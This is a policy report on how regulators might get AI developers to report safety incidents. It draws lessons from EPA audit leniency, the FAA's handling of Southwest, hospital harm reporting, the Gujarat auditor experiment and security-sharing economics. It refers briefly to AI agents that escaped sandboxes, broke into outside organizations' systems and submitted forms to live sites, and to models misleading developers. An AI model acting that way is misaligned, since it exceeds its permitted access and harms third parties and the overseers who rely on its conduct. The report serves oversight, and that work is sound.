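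In *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance*, Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) studied auditing among manufacturers in Michigan. Facilities with poor records were less likely to audit. After accounting for differences in who audits, they found no significant long-run effect of auditing on compliance. This doesn't directly contradict Toffel and Short, because a company can audit without disclosing anything, but it suggests that looking for problems is not enough by itself to improve compliance.

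Together with Stafford's results, these findings suggest that regulators may have reduced scrutiny most where they had the least reason to. Facilities with poor records got by far the largest reduction in inspections when they disclosed, but there is no good evidence that they improved. The studies cover different laws and years, so the mismatch may be smaller than it looks.

The evidence on state immunity laws is similar. Stafford finds that these laws increased disclosure, but Guerrero and Innes's data suggest that complete immunity led to more pollution. Disclosure counts alone would have made the laws look successful.

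I think regulators should reduce the penalty for companies that disclose, but not the scrutiny. A developer that reports a model escaping its sandbox could get a smaller fine, or none, and still have to let someone examine the sandbox. This removes one of the reasons to report, and by Stafford's reasoning some companies may need lighter enforcement to persuade them to do so. But in a safety-case regime, the main purpose of a report is to prompt that examination. Researchers won't be able to repeat these studies on frontier developers, because there are too few of them to compare those that disclose with those that don't.

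### Southwest's missed inspections

The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program offers airlines leniency similar to what the NASA system offers individual pilots. If an airline discovers that it has broken a safety rule and promptly tells the FAA, before the agency learns of it elsewhere, the FAA closes the case with a letter instead of a fine. The violation must also be inadvertent, and the airline must stop it immediately and propose a lasting fix that the FAA finds satisfactory.

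On 15 March 2007, Southwest Airlines used the program to disclose that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. By the FAA's later count, those aircraft had made 59,791 flights while overdue. The program required the airline to have stopped the violation, but the aircraft made another 1,451 flights over the next eight days. The FAA supervisor who oversaw Southwest's maintenance knew about the flights and let them continue. Southwest later found fatigue cracks in six of the aircraft.

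The affair became public because two FAA inspectors, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, took it to Congress, which held a hearing in April 2008. The FAA had proposed a fine of $10.2 million the month before, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA office had grown too close to Southwest and had repeatedly accepted its disclosures without making sure the airline had fixed the underlying problem.

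The program's written conditions were sensible, and Southwest had plainly not met them, but the checking failed. The office that received the disclosure also decided whether it qualified, and had worked with the airline for years. Once the office accepted the disclosure, Southwest was protected from a fine for flights that were still going on. This was worse than having no program, because an inspector who found those flights independently could have grounded the aircraft without an argument about whether the matter was already closed.

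Mills and Reiss take a more favorable view of the FAA's disclosure programs in *Secondary Learning and the Unintended Benefits of Collaborative Mechanisms* (2014). Drawing on interviews, they argue that the programs teach regulators and airlines more than the facts of the disclosed violation, and call this secondary learning. An inspector who works through a missed inspection with an airline's engineers may come to understand how the airline schedules its maintenance and where else that could go wrong. Reviewers of AI safety cases need this kind of knowledge. However, interviews can't establish that airlines broke fewer rules as a result, and the close contact that lets an inspector learn was also the problem at Southwest.

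An easy precaution would be to have a second official, with no working relationship with the company, confirm that the violation has stopped before the leniency takes effect. For an AI developer, that might mean checking that engineers have closed the gap in the sandbox before training restarts.

### A duty to report, with protection attached

Reporting under the EPA and FAA programs is voluntary. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) instead requires companies in sectors such as energy, banking and communications to report, and protects those that comply. They must report a substantial cyber incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

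When a company submits a report, regulators generally may not use information obtained solely from that report to bring an enforcement action against the company. The public can't obtain the report through a freedom-of-information request, and submitting it doesn't waive legal privilege. Victims of an attack can still sue over the attack itself, but nobody can use the report as evidence in a lawsuit.

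If CISA believes that a company has failed to report, it first asks for the information. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to enforce it in court. CISA may pass subpoenaed information to regulators and prosecutors, so that information lacks the main protection given to a company's own report.

In the terms of the earlier inequality, CIRCIA lowers the penalty for reporting and part of the secrecy cost, and makes the consequences of concealment worse. Its weak point is the detection probability, because a company confident that nobody will find out risks little. CISA can subpoena a company only if it has some reason to think that an incident occurred, and the law sets no fine for failing to report.

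There is hardly any experience by which to judge the reporting duty, because it begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. Even on that schedule, companies would have been reporting for at most a few months by November 2026.

CIRCIA would also not require the developer to report in most of the AI incidents of 2026, because it applies to the company that suffers an attack. If an AI agent in training broke into a power company, the power company would have to report it, but the developer would have to only if the incident had also disrupted its own systems.

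### What leniency could AI developers get?

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a US Senate bill, offers some protections to those who report AI incidents, but no relief from penalties. NIST would set up a channel for companies, public bodies, civil-society groups and academics to voluntarily report confirmed or suspected incidents. The bill defines a safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment, a far wider definition than California's. An agent's escape from its sandbox would probably qualify even if it harmed nobody.

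The bill would exempt these reports from federal and state public-records laws, and a company that filed one would keep its trade-secret protection and legal privilege. NIST would publish incidents in a public database without naming those affected, unless they agreed. It would have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident. But the section does not bar an agency from using a report to penalize the company that sent it.

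Two other clauses in the bill could be mistaken for a safe harbor. The first bars lawsuits over the sharing of information, but only under a separate program for exchanging intelligence about foreign threats with companies that supply AI to the federal government. The second covers developers that release a model without first giving the National Security Agency 21 days' access to it. Before the attorney general brings a case, the developer has seven days to withdraw the model and grant the access. If it doesn't, the minimum fine is $100,000 a day.

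Protecting companies' secrets without reducing penalties may be a reasonable choice, since confidentiality can persuade a company to report when immunity from a small fine can't. Warner's bill provides some of that protection, but it can't do much to stop customers from guessing which developer a database entry describes, which would often be easy with so few developers.

The safe-harbor trials that GovAI proposes would go further. GovAI also wants developers to make plans to fix their failures, and someone to check that they carry them out. That follow-up was missing at Southwest, so the two recommendations should be adopted together.

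Applying the EPA's conditions to the events of 2026 shows how much would depend on the details of such a pilot:

- **The Hugging Face breach** would probably not qualify. OpenAI announced its role a day after working it out, but the victim had already made the attack public, so an investigation might well have reached OpenAI anyway.
- **The Philadelphia police tip** looks better. Anthropic seems to have found it without outside help and told the police within 11 days, comfortably inside the EPA's 21.
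- **The visa forms** run into the rule against repeats, because Anthropic's model submitted applications to the live site in both May and August.

The rule against repeats is the hardest to transfer to AI. A model that misbehaves in one training run may well misbehave in others, and a reviewer needs to hear about repeat incidents at least as much as the first. A developer that loses its protection for three years after one report has a reason to describe later incidents as something else, or not to look for them. Without the rule, however, a developer could keep disclosing the same failure without fixing it, as Southwest did. A compromise would be to protect repeat reports only if an outsider confirms each repair.

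An AI safe harbor would also need to change the EPA's condition on voluntary discovery, which rules out a discount for violations found through legally required monitoring. California can fine a large developer for not following its own published framework, so monitoring promised in a framework is arguably a legal requirement. If the safe harbor copied the EPA's wording, a developer could lose protection for incidents found by the monitoring it had promised, and might respond by promising less monitoring.

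### Relief for the companies that AI attacks

In November 2026, the White House's AI task force discussed liability protection for companies facing cyberattacks, not a safe harbor for AI developers. According to CNA's report on the task force's statement about its 12 November meeting, members discussed how critical infrastructure providers could disclose details of vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emil Michael separately described his progress on standards for how AI developers report their own safety incidents, and CNA mentions no legal relief in connection with those standards. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* likewise describes the beneficiaries as companies that suffer cyberattacks because AI has overwhelmed their defenses.

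More important for compliance, the two accounts give different reasons for the relief. In CNA's, it is meant to encourage companies to report. In Geller's, the task force urges regulators not to take enforcement action against companies hit by such attacks, on the grounds that defenses that were reasonable a short time ago no longer are. Relief that a company gets whether or not it reports encourages reporting only by making a report less risky. It may also weaken the company's reason to improve its defenses. Making the relief conditional on a prompt report, as CIRCIA does, would avoid the first problem, and excluding companies that had neglected basic security would reduce the second.

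Relief for victims could still affect developers indirectly. If more victims felt safe describing what had happened to them, as Hugging Face did, developers would have to assume that a concealed incident was more likely to come out. That would make reporting more attractive even to a developer without immunity.

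## How are unreported incidents found?

A company that expects a concealed incident to stay hidden has little reason to report it, even if the law offers leniency. A regulator therefore needs to estimate how many incidents go unreported, and the best way is to count incidents independently and compare that count with the reports. Investigators have done this for patients harmed in American hospitals and for aircraft that hit birds, with very different results. To find out what a particular company has left out, a regulator usually needs an outsider with access to the company's records. An experiment in India suggests that such outsiders are far more truthful when the company neither chooses nor pays them.

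### What hospitals missed

In the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the US health department's watchdog made its own count of patient harm and compared it with hospitals' records:

1. It drew a random sample of 780 patients from the nearly one million people on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans, who left a hospital in October 2008.
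2. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records for signs of harm. Physicians then reviewed 420 cases and identified 302 harmful events, ranging from temporary injuries to deaths.
3. It asked each hospital whether its incident reporting systems had captured the event. The replies covered 293 events.

The hospitals' systems had captured only 40 of them, or 14%. They had captured two of the 18 most serious events, which killed or permanently disabled a patient. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the hospitals were answering questions about events from two years earlier and may have held back confidential records for fear of lawsuits.

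Hospital administrators said that staff probably hadn't recognized 62% of all the events in the sample as reportable, often because nobody had made a visible mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were events of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. The administrators did not cite fear of punishment, but it may still have played a part, because they were guessing at other people's motives and few managers would volunteer that their staff are afraid of them. Confusion about what to report clearly mattered too. Staff reported every patient fall but only one of 17 events involving catheters, and none of the 34 hospitals that took part in follow-up interviews kept a list of events that staff had to report.

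In July 2025, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals were still missing half of patient harm events, often because they defined harm narrowly. The improvement over the earlier study may be smaller than it looks, because the 2025 study also counted events that hospitals had caught through other kinds of surveillance.

Hospitals did not always tell the authorities about events they had captured internally. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, and that they reported five of those 15. If hospitals also miss half of the events they must report, the authorities hear about roughly one in six. Fifteen events is a very small sample, but together the two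 studies distinguish failing to detect events from failing to report them.

### What airports reported

Bird strikes seem to be reported much more fully, though it isn't clear how much more. Wei and Heim cite an estimate of 91% for commercial aircraft, from Richard Dolbeer's 2015 study. But Avionics Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015), describing a report by Dolbeer, gives a reporting rate of 47% for 2009 to 2013, up from 42% in the previous five years.

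The two figures may cover different sets of collisions, because the lower one seems to include private flying. In 2024, private and other general-aviation aircraft accounted for about 15% of reported strikes. If the share was similar in the earlier period, both figures could be right only if general aviation reported about one strike in eight. That is possible, but the disagreement makes the 91% estimate less certain. Even the lower figure is more than three times the hospitals' 14%.

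The trend in damaging wildlife strikes gives a separate check on whether reporting has improved. According to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025), reported strikes per 100,000 takeoffs and landings at airports certified for passenger service more than tripled between 2000 and 2024. Damaging strikes, which are harder to overlook, rose by only 4%. The average weight of the birds in the reports fell by 64%, so people had evidently begun to report many more harmless collisions with small birds.

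Reports of wildlife strikes doubled between 2000 and 2015, while damaging strikes near airports fell from 398 to 259 a year, according to Dolbeer, Begier and Weller (2018) in *The National Wildlife Strike Database*. Some news outlets concluded from the rise in reports that the danger was growing. Dolbeer and colleagues warn against judging an airport by its total strikes, because some airports report small birds more diligently than others.

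### Why birds are easier to count than infections

A bird strike often leaves physical evidence, such as feathers in an engine or a carcass on the runway, while a patient's infection may look like part of the illness that brought him to the hospital. A collision with a goose is also clearly a bird strike, but hospital staff had to decide whether an expected complication counted as harm.

More people can report a bird strike, too. In 2024, airport staff filed 63% of the reports, pilots 18% and air traffic controllers 10%. For 16% of strikes, the FAA received more than one type of report. The agency also has specialists search other sources for strikes missing from its database. In the 2012 hospital study, nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports, and most of the other events probably had few witnesses who understood what they were seeing.

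Bird strikes also differ from AI incidents in how much blame they carry. Nobody expects a pilot to avoid a sparrow, so he loses only a few minutes by reporting a strike. Most bird-strike reporting is voluntary, although since 2012 controllers have had to report strikes they know about. AIN (2015) noted Dolbeer's conclusion that general mandatory reporting was unnecessary, because there were already enough reports to track national trends. That reasoning doesn't carry over to a safety case, because a single unreported sandbox escape can leave a false claim in place, whereas one missing bird-strike report hardly changes a national trend.

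Some AI incidents are easier to discover than others. An agent that connects to an outside server leaves a record that another person can recognize, like a carcass on a runway. A model that misleads its developer is more like a hospital infection, because the people closest to it may not realize that anything went wrong.

### Estimating what developers miss

An AI regulator could copy the hospital study by having independent reviewers read the logs from a random sample of a developer's training runs. The regulator would then check whether each incident the reviewers found was in the developer's internal records, and whether the developer had reported it. This would give separate estimates of how often the developer detects incidents and how often it reports them.

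The main difficulty is that serious AI incidents are probably much rarer than harm in hospitals, which affected about a quarter of the patients. If one run in 10,000 contains an incident, reviewers would need to sample about 200,000 runs to find 20. They would have to screen the logs with software first, as the nurses and coders screened medical records, and the software could miss the same incidents as the developer's own monitoring.

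A regulator can also estimate how many incidents were missed by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 40 sandbox escapes in a year, outside reviewers independently find 30, and 12 escapes are on both lists. The monitoring therefore caught 12 of the reviewers' 30, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all escapes, there were about 100, of which 42 are on neither list. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. It underestimates the total when both lists tend to contain the same obvious cases, which seems likely here.

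### The Gujarat audit experiment

Reviewers help only if they report what they find. The best evidence on how to make them do so comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published in 2013. The Indian state of Gujarat already required many industrial plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

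The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly left 240 of them under the existing system and put 233 under a new one with four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no say.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of negotiating a price with the plant.
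- **Back-checks.** Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements at the same plants.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed more closely with the back-checks.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that let their clients pass.

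Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful about the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people.

The plants' emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with plants under the old system, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Those polluters had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator was most likely to penalize extreme violations. Better audits might have achieved little if nobody had acted on them.

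Random assignment and central payment together removed the auditor's reason to please the plant. Random assignment kept the plant from rewarding a favorable report with another contract, and central payment kept it from bargaining over the auditor's fee. Back-checks and accuracy pay gave the auditor a reason to be careful and honest, since even one with no client to please might still invent readings to save himself a trip.

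However, the researchers tested the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much any one of them would have achieved alone. A government that adopted only central payment could not count on the same results.

AI logs would be easier to back-check than chimney emissions because a second team can read the same log as the first. Emissions vary from day to day, so two auditors can honestly record different readings. Randomly assigning reviewers would be harder for AI because few organizations are qualified to review a frontier developer. With only four or five reviewers and a similar number of companies, each reviewer would soon be assigned the same company again. Paying reviewers from a common pool would still help, because a reviewer could not lose its fee over an unwelcome finding.

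### Who could find an AI incident

The channels that exist or are planned for AI differ in who pays for them and in what they can reach.

| Channel | Who pays | Access | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party compliance review | The developer | Whatever the developer agrees to, from published policies to code and monitoring systems | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Illinois's annual audit, from 2028 | The developer, which hires the auditor | Evidence of compliance with the law and of internal controls; access to raw logs is uncertain | Incidents whose records are gone by the time of the audit |
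| Embedded outside evaluators | Uncertain; the developer agrees the terms | Continuing access, but less than an employee's at OpenAI, in thezvi's judgment | Work in teams or systems closed to them |
| Whistleblowers | Nobody; the employee risks her career | What she sees in her job | Incidents nobody noticed, or that fall outside the legal protection |
| Victims | The victim | The victim's own systems | Incidents inside the developer, and harm that doesn't look like the work of AI |
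| Stored logs and agent attribution | Whoever keeps the records | Depends on who may read them | Deleted records and actions that nobody logged |

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how an outside body could check whether a developer follows its own published framework. As of May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. In the paper's least demanding version, an accounting firm reads policies and organization charts, and the company publicly acknowledges that a review took place. The most demanding version adds technical experts, staff interviews, internal reports and access to technical systems, and the company publishes a summary of the results.

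A review that checks only how a company is organized is unlikely to find an unreported incident. An organization chart can show that someone is in charge of monitoring, but not that he switched it off in July. Interviews may be especially useful because employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. But they may also censor themselves, particularly if the company will learn who spoke.

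Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to increase compliance, but they rely on research from other fields, such as a finding that employees tend to perform better when they anticipate an audit. In Gujarat, more than half of the plants under the old audit system broke the particulate limit even though they knew an auditor was coming. I think expecting a review changes behavior only if people believe the reviewer will report bad news.

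From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. National Law Review reports that the auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. The audit covers internal controls and whether the developer substantially complies with the law. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version and send them to the emergency-management agency and the attorney general. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

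These rules are stricter than a voluntary review, but the developer still hires its own auditor, as Gujarat plants did under the old system. An auditor who owns no shares in the developer may meet the independence requirement and still want next year's contract. Illinois could keep the audit and change who hires the auditor, for example by collecting the fees itself and assigning auditors from an approved list. It could also pay a second team to repeat part of each audit. The state already charges large developers fees under the same law, so central collection would not be entirely new.

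An auditor should also examine how a company looks for incidents. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that hospital accreditors reviewed how a hospital used its incident data, but looked into how it collected the data only if a problem emerged. A hospital that missed most patient harm could therefore pass. An AI auditor who checked only how a developer handled recorded incidents would make the same mistake.

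In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. OpenAI signed its agreements with four organizations in November. An embedded evaluator who is there every week can ask about an odd result while the engineers still remember it, whereas an annual auditor may never learn about it. It is less clear that embedded evaluators stay independent, because they need the company's goodwill to do their work. The FAA office at Southwest shows how a long relationship can weaken oversight even when the overseer is a public official. Rotating the evaluators would reduce that danger, though each newcomer would need time to learn the developer's systems.

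A promise of access is also weaker than a duty to grant it. If an evaluator finds something embarrassing, the developer may be able to narrow the agreement or let it expire. Evaluators would be in a stronger position if the agreements let them report serious findings to an authority without the developer's permission.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has hidden from its reviewers, as two FAA inspectors did when they told Congress about Southwest. Illinois's law forbids retaliation against covered employees who report violations of the law or conduct that creates a substantial danger to public safety through catastrophic AI risk. It also requires large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports.

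The narrow legal definition of an incident weakens whistleblower protection. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's systems without injuring anyone, and its developer doesn't report it. If the break-in isn't a "critical safety incident", concealing it may be legal. To be protected, an engineer who reveals it would have to argue that her employer's conduct created a catastrophic danger or broke a promise in its published framework. She may not want to risk her job on that argument. A wider duty to report would therefore protect more whistleblowers, even if the whistleblower rules stayed the same.

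Victims can report incidents without risking a contract with the developer. But a regulator that relied on them would hear mostly from technology companies like Hugging Face, which are better able than other victims to recognize when an AI agent caused an incident.

### Records that outlast the incident

All of these channels except an immediate witness depend on records. If a developer deleted its logs after 90 days, which TechRadar gives as the typical period, an auditor who visited once a year could read the raw logs for only about a quarter of the year. The auditor could still see earlier incidents that the developer had written up, but the logs of those that nobody had noticed would be gone. To prevent this, audits would have to be more frequent, or the developer would have to keep its logs for at least as long as the interval between audits.

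Keeping every log for years would be expensive, and the logs may contain private or dangerous material. A developer could instead keep full records of any run in which an agent had access to tools or a network, and a random sample of the rest. It should not keep only the runs its monitoring flagged, because the purpose is to find incidents the monitoring missed. Reviewers would also need some assurance that nobody had edited the logs. A simple way to provide it is to deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log with an outside body. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents, but if anyone later changed the log, it would no longer match the fingerprint.

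Victims also have to work out whose agent they have found, as Hugging Face had to in July. GovAI's proposal for better tracing would help only if it worked for agents that had left their intended environment. An identifier that the agent attaches to its messages is easy to lose or leave off. Developers could instead send all traffic from their test systems through network addresses registered to them, but an agent that escaped through an unexpected route or took over someone else's computer might appear to come from somewhere else.

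Better attribution would also raise the chance that a concealed incident comes to light, and with it the developer's reason to report.

### Do audits leak secrets?

Developers can reasonably object to all this access. A reviewer who can see how a company secures its systems also learns where they are weak, and may store that information carelessly. Reviewers might also learn training methods or release dates that competitors would like to know. The worst leak would be a model's weights, which could give a thief the whole product. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure shows that the danger is real, but it covers many kinds of third parties and doesn't include the number of engagements that went safely, so it can't be used to estimate how risky an audit is.

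Homewood and colleagues propose to reduce it with methods from other sensitive industries:

- The company vets reviewers much as it vets its own staff.
- Each reviewer gets access only to the material that his part of the work requires.
- The system records every file that a reviewer opens.
- Reviewers read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room, and check equipment in and out.

Another suggestion is that the company be selective about what it shares. This reduces the risk of a leak, but the company could withhold the logs that would reveal unreported incidents. It would be better to restrict where reviewers read the logs than which logs they can choose. For example, reviewers could select training runs at random from a complete list and inspect the logs on the company's premises, without taking copies away. They would rarely need the model's weights to find out whether an agent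 had contacted an outside server.

A review can also improve security by finding weaknesses before an attacker does. Homewood and colleagues point out that banks and cloud providers routinely let private firms review their security, and that Anthropic already has an outside certification for its security. Reviews still carry some risk and take staff time, and both burdens are harder for a small developer to bear. But secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing logs, or to giving them to a competitor, than to letting a vetted reviewer read them in a locked room.

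## Will competing developers exchange safety data?

Competing AI developers already exchange some safety data, mostly about outsiders who attack or copy their models. They have less reason to warn one another about their own failures. Between April and July 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all got into the systems of real organizations during tests. An early warning from one developer might have led the others to check their test environments.

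### Why each company would rather listen

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two companies that are each trying to prevent breaches of their computers. Company 1 chooses its spending, *x₁*, to minimize its total expected cost:

***P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁***

*P* is the chance of a breach, *L₁* is the loss from one, *x₂* is the other company's spending, and *θ₂* is the fraction of its security knowledge that the other company shares, from 0 to 1. Spending by either company lowers *P*, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before.

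In the simplest version of the model, knowledge from the other company is a perfect substitute for a company's own spending. If each company would spend $10 million alone, each will spend $10 million minus the value of the knowledge it receives. All amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Who shares half of its knowledge | Company 1 spends | Company 2 spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
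| Both | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Only company 2 | 5 | 10 |

Both companies are equally secure in all three cases, so sharing saves each of them $3.3 million. But company 1 saves more if it stops sharing while company 2 continues. Company 2 then has to pay for all its own security, while company 1 receives half the benefit and spends only $5 million. Company 2 now gains nothing by sharing, so it has no reason to continue. Gordon and colleagues conclude that companies free to choose will share nothing.

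This happens even though sharing has no drawbacks of its own in the model. Nobody leaks the information or sues over it, and a company loses nothing if its rival becomes safer. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that one company profits from another's breach, which they note would be a further reason to withhold information. This reason probably applies to AI developers, since a customer who leaves one after an incident may well go to another. But an incident can also hurt the whole industry, for instance by prompting stricter rules, so developers have some interest in each other's safety.

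Sharing doesn't necessarily make companies safer, because they may respond by spending less on security. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a company that receives shared information cuts its own spending so much that its chance of a breach rises from 1.85 to 1.94 in a thousand. The company is still better off, because it saves more than it loses. An AI developer could similarly receive a rival's collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and then do less testing of its own.

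Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member of a sharing group for the other members' actual losses, minus a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected under ideal behavior. A company that withheld a useful warning would then pay for the resulting losses. The group would need to verify every loss and estimate how likely each breach was, which would be very hard for sandbox escapes. A cruder rule would give access only to members who contribute, but trivial contributions could satisfy it.

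### When rivals gain from sharing

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, get a more hopeful result by assuming that security affects sales. In their model, two companies with competing products decide how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, then set their prices.

A company that shares information about its breaches with a competitor risks a leak, which would drive away customers. But sharing also reassures the competitor's customers, who expect the competitor to become better protected. The competitor can then charge more, which reduces the pressure on prices and lets the first company charge more too. This gain exceeds the cost of leaks only at low levels of sharing, so companies share some information but not all of it.

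Companies whose products are close substitutes share more in this model, because they have the most to gain from gentler price competition. Large companies also share more. Both findings seem encouraging for frontier AI, but they depend on two assumptions:

- **Customers must respond well to sharing.** If it makes them trust the products less, the companies share nothing. AI customers can see that a developer has joined an exchange, but they can't see whether it contributes anything.
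- **Shared knowledge must not make the rival much cheaper to run.** If it lowers the cost of each sale, the rival can cut its prices, and sharing becomes less attractive. Some AI safeguards have costs of this kind, since a filter that checks every answer costs more as usage grows. A developer might happily share a jailbreak but keep quiet about a cheaper filter.

Gal-Or and Ghose find that companies acting separately share less security information than would be best for society. They favor letting companies coordinate on security, as long as the companies don't also coordinate on prices.

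Membership figures are a poor guide to how much information companies share. InfraGard, a government-backed group for exchanging security information, grew from 277 members in October 2000 to more than 6,700 in February 2003, but Gal-Or and Ghose still called for studies of how much such groups exchange.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the arrangement that all its members signed in March 2025. It is voluntary, and it covers three kinds of information:

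- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them. Members can share details of likely attackers and their methods.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

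Companies that receive information under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement may use it only for nine safety and security purposes, including testing models, improving safeguards, planning for incidents and fixing weaknesses in their own systems. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its published descriptions mention no minimum contribution and no penalty for members that share nothing, so the agreement doesn't appear to address free-riding.

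Most of the examples concern what outsiders might do to a model or with it. The misconfigured DNS server from the beginning of this report could count as a vulnerability, but it isn't an obvious fit because the agent escapes through the developer's own mistake. A company that warns other members about a misconfigured sandbox reveals its own carelessness, whereas it can warn them about a jailbreak without admitting to much, since every developer's models have been jailbroken.

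In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, which had supported efforts to make their models safer. The Forum also used the exchange to develop test data and guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes in biology and cybersecurity. In May, it said the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

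These are the Forum's own claims, and it published no figures with them. The Forum could publish how many warnings each member had sent, how quickly, and how many led another member to change something, without revealing the warnings' contents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and assesses developers' safety practices, found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. It also found no public evidence that xAI, which isn't a member, systematically shares data about incidents or model failures with other companies.

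In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* independently reported that the three companies were using the Forum's exchange to detect unauthorized distillation, which is training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Distillation is an easy subject for cooperation because the culprits are outside the group and cost every member money. The companies' willingness to share data about it is therefore weak evidence that they would share data about their own mistakes.

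The incidents of 2026 would be a better test. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all signed the agreement before their models got into other organizations' systems, but it isn't publicly known whether any of them warned the others. Anthropic and Google may not have detected their own incidents in time to warn OpenAI before July. If they did detect them in time, it would be useful for the Forum to say whether they sent a warning and what the recipients did with it.

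### How airlines and oil companies pool data

Two American systems pool safety data from many competing companies. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) started in 2007 and combines flight recorder data with safety reports from airline staff. SafeOCS collects reports from companies that drill for oil and gas offshore.

| | ASIAS | SafeOCS |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government | The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which doesn't regulate drilling |
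| What companies contribute | Voluntary flight data and safety reports | Voluntary reports of near misses; compulsory reports of failed well-control equipment since 2016 |
| Legal protection | Exemption from freedom-of-information requests; agreements that limit use to safety | Statistical use only; staff who knowingly disclose a company's data can go to prison |
| Participation | From a small group to about 40 airlines, with nearly all US airline flights | Wide where reporting is compulsory, narrower where it is voluntary |
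| Measured effect on safety | None that researchers have separated from other causes | None that researchers have separated from other causes |

ASIAS shows that competitors will voluntarily pool sensitive data if they trust whoever holds it. An airline can compare its own rate of, say, unstable landings with the industry's, but it can't see another airline's. The comparison works only if the airline supplies its own data, which gives it a reason to take part that Gordon and colleagues' model leaves out. AI developers could get a similar benefit from comparing how often their agents try to leave a sandbox, if they all counted attempts the same way.

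It is harder to show that ASIAS made flying safer. The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by about 83% between 1998 and 2008, but ASIAS existed for only the last year or so of that period. Fatal airline accidents have since become so rare that their number is a poor measure of any single program's effect.

The protections can also make oversight harder. In 2013, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA inspectors, who oversee individual airlines, had only limited access to ASIAS and couldn't make full use of what the industry had learned. SafeOCS's legal protection is even stricter, since the offshore regulator can't use a company's report against that company. This encourages candid reports about industry-wide problems, but it doesn't help a regulator judge whether one company's safety case still holds.

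### Six members, five suspects

If one of 41 airlines submits an anonymous report, each of the others has 40 possible authors to consider. In a group of six developers, each recipient has only five. If the report describes a test that only two of those five are likely to have run, the recipient has a one-in-two chance of guessing correctly. And if all five recipients tell each other that they didn't write the report, they can identify the author by elimination, even if the report contains no technical detail.

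An exchange can make identification harder in three ways, but each makes the warning less useful.

An exchange for safety data might aggregate reports, publishing a problem only after three members have reported it and then giving only the number of cases. This would hold back the first report of a new failure, which is the one other developers most need. The total would also leave out how the failure happened, so recipients wouldn't know what to fix.

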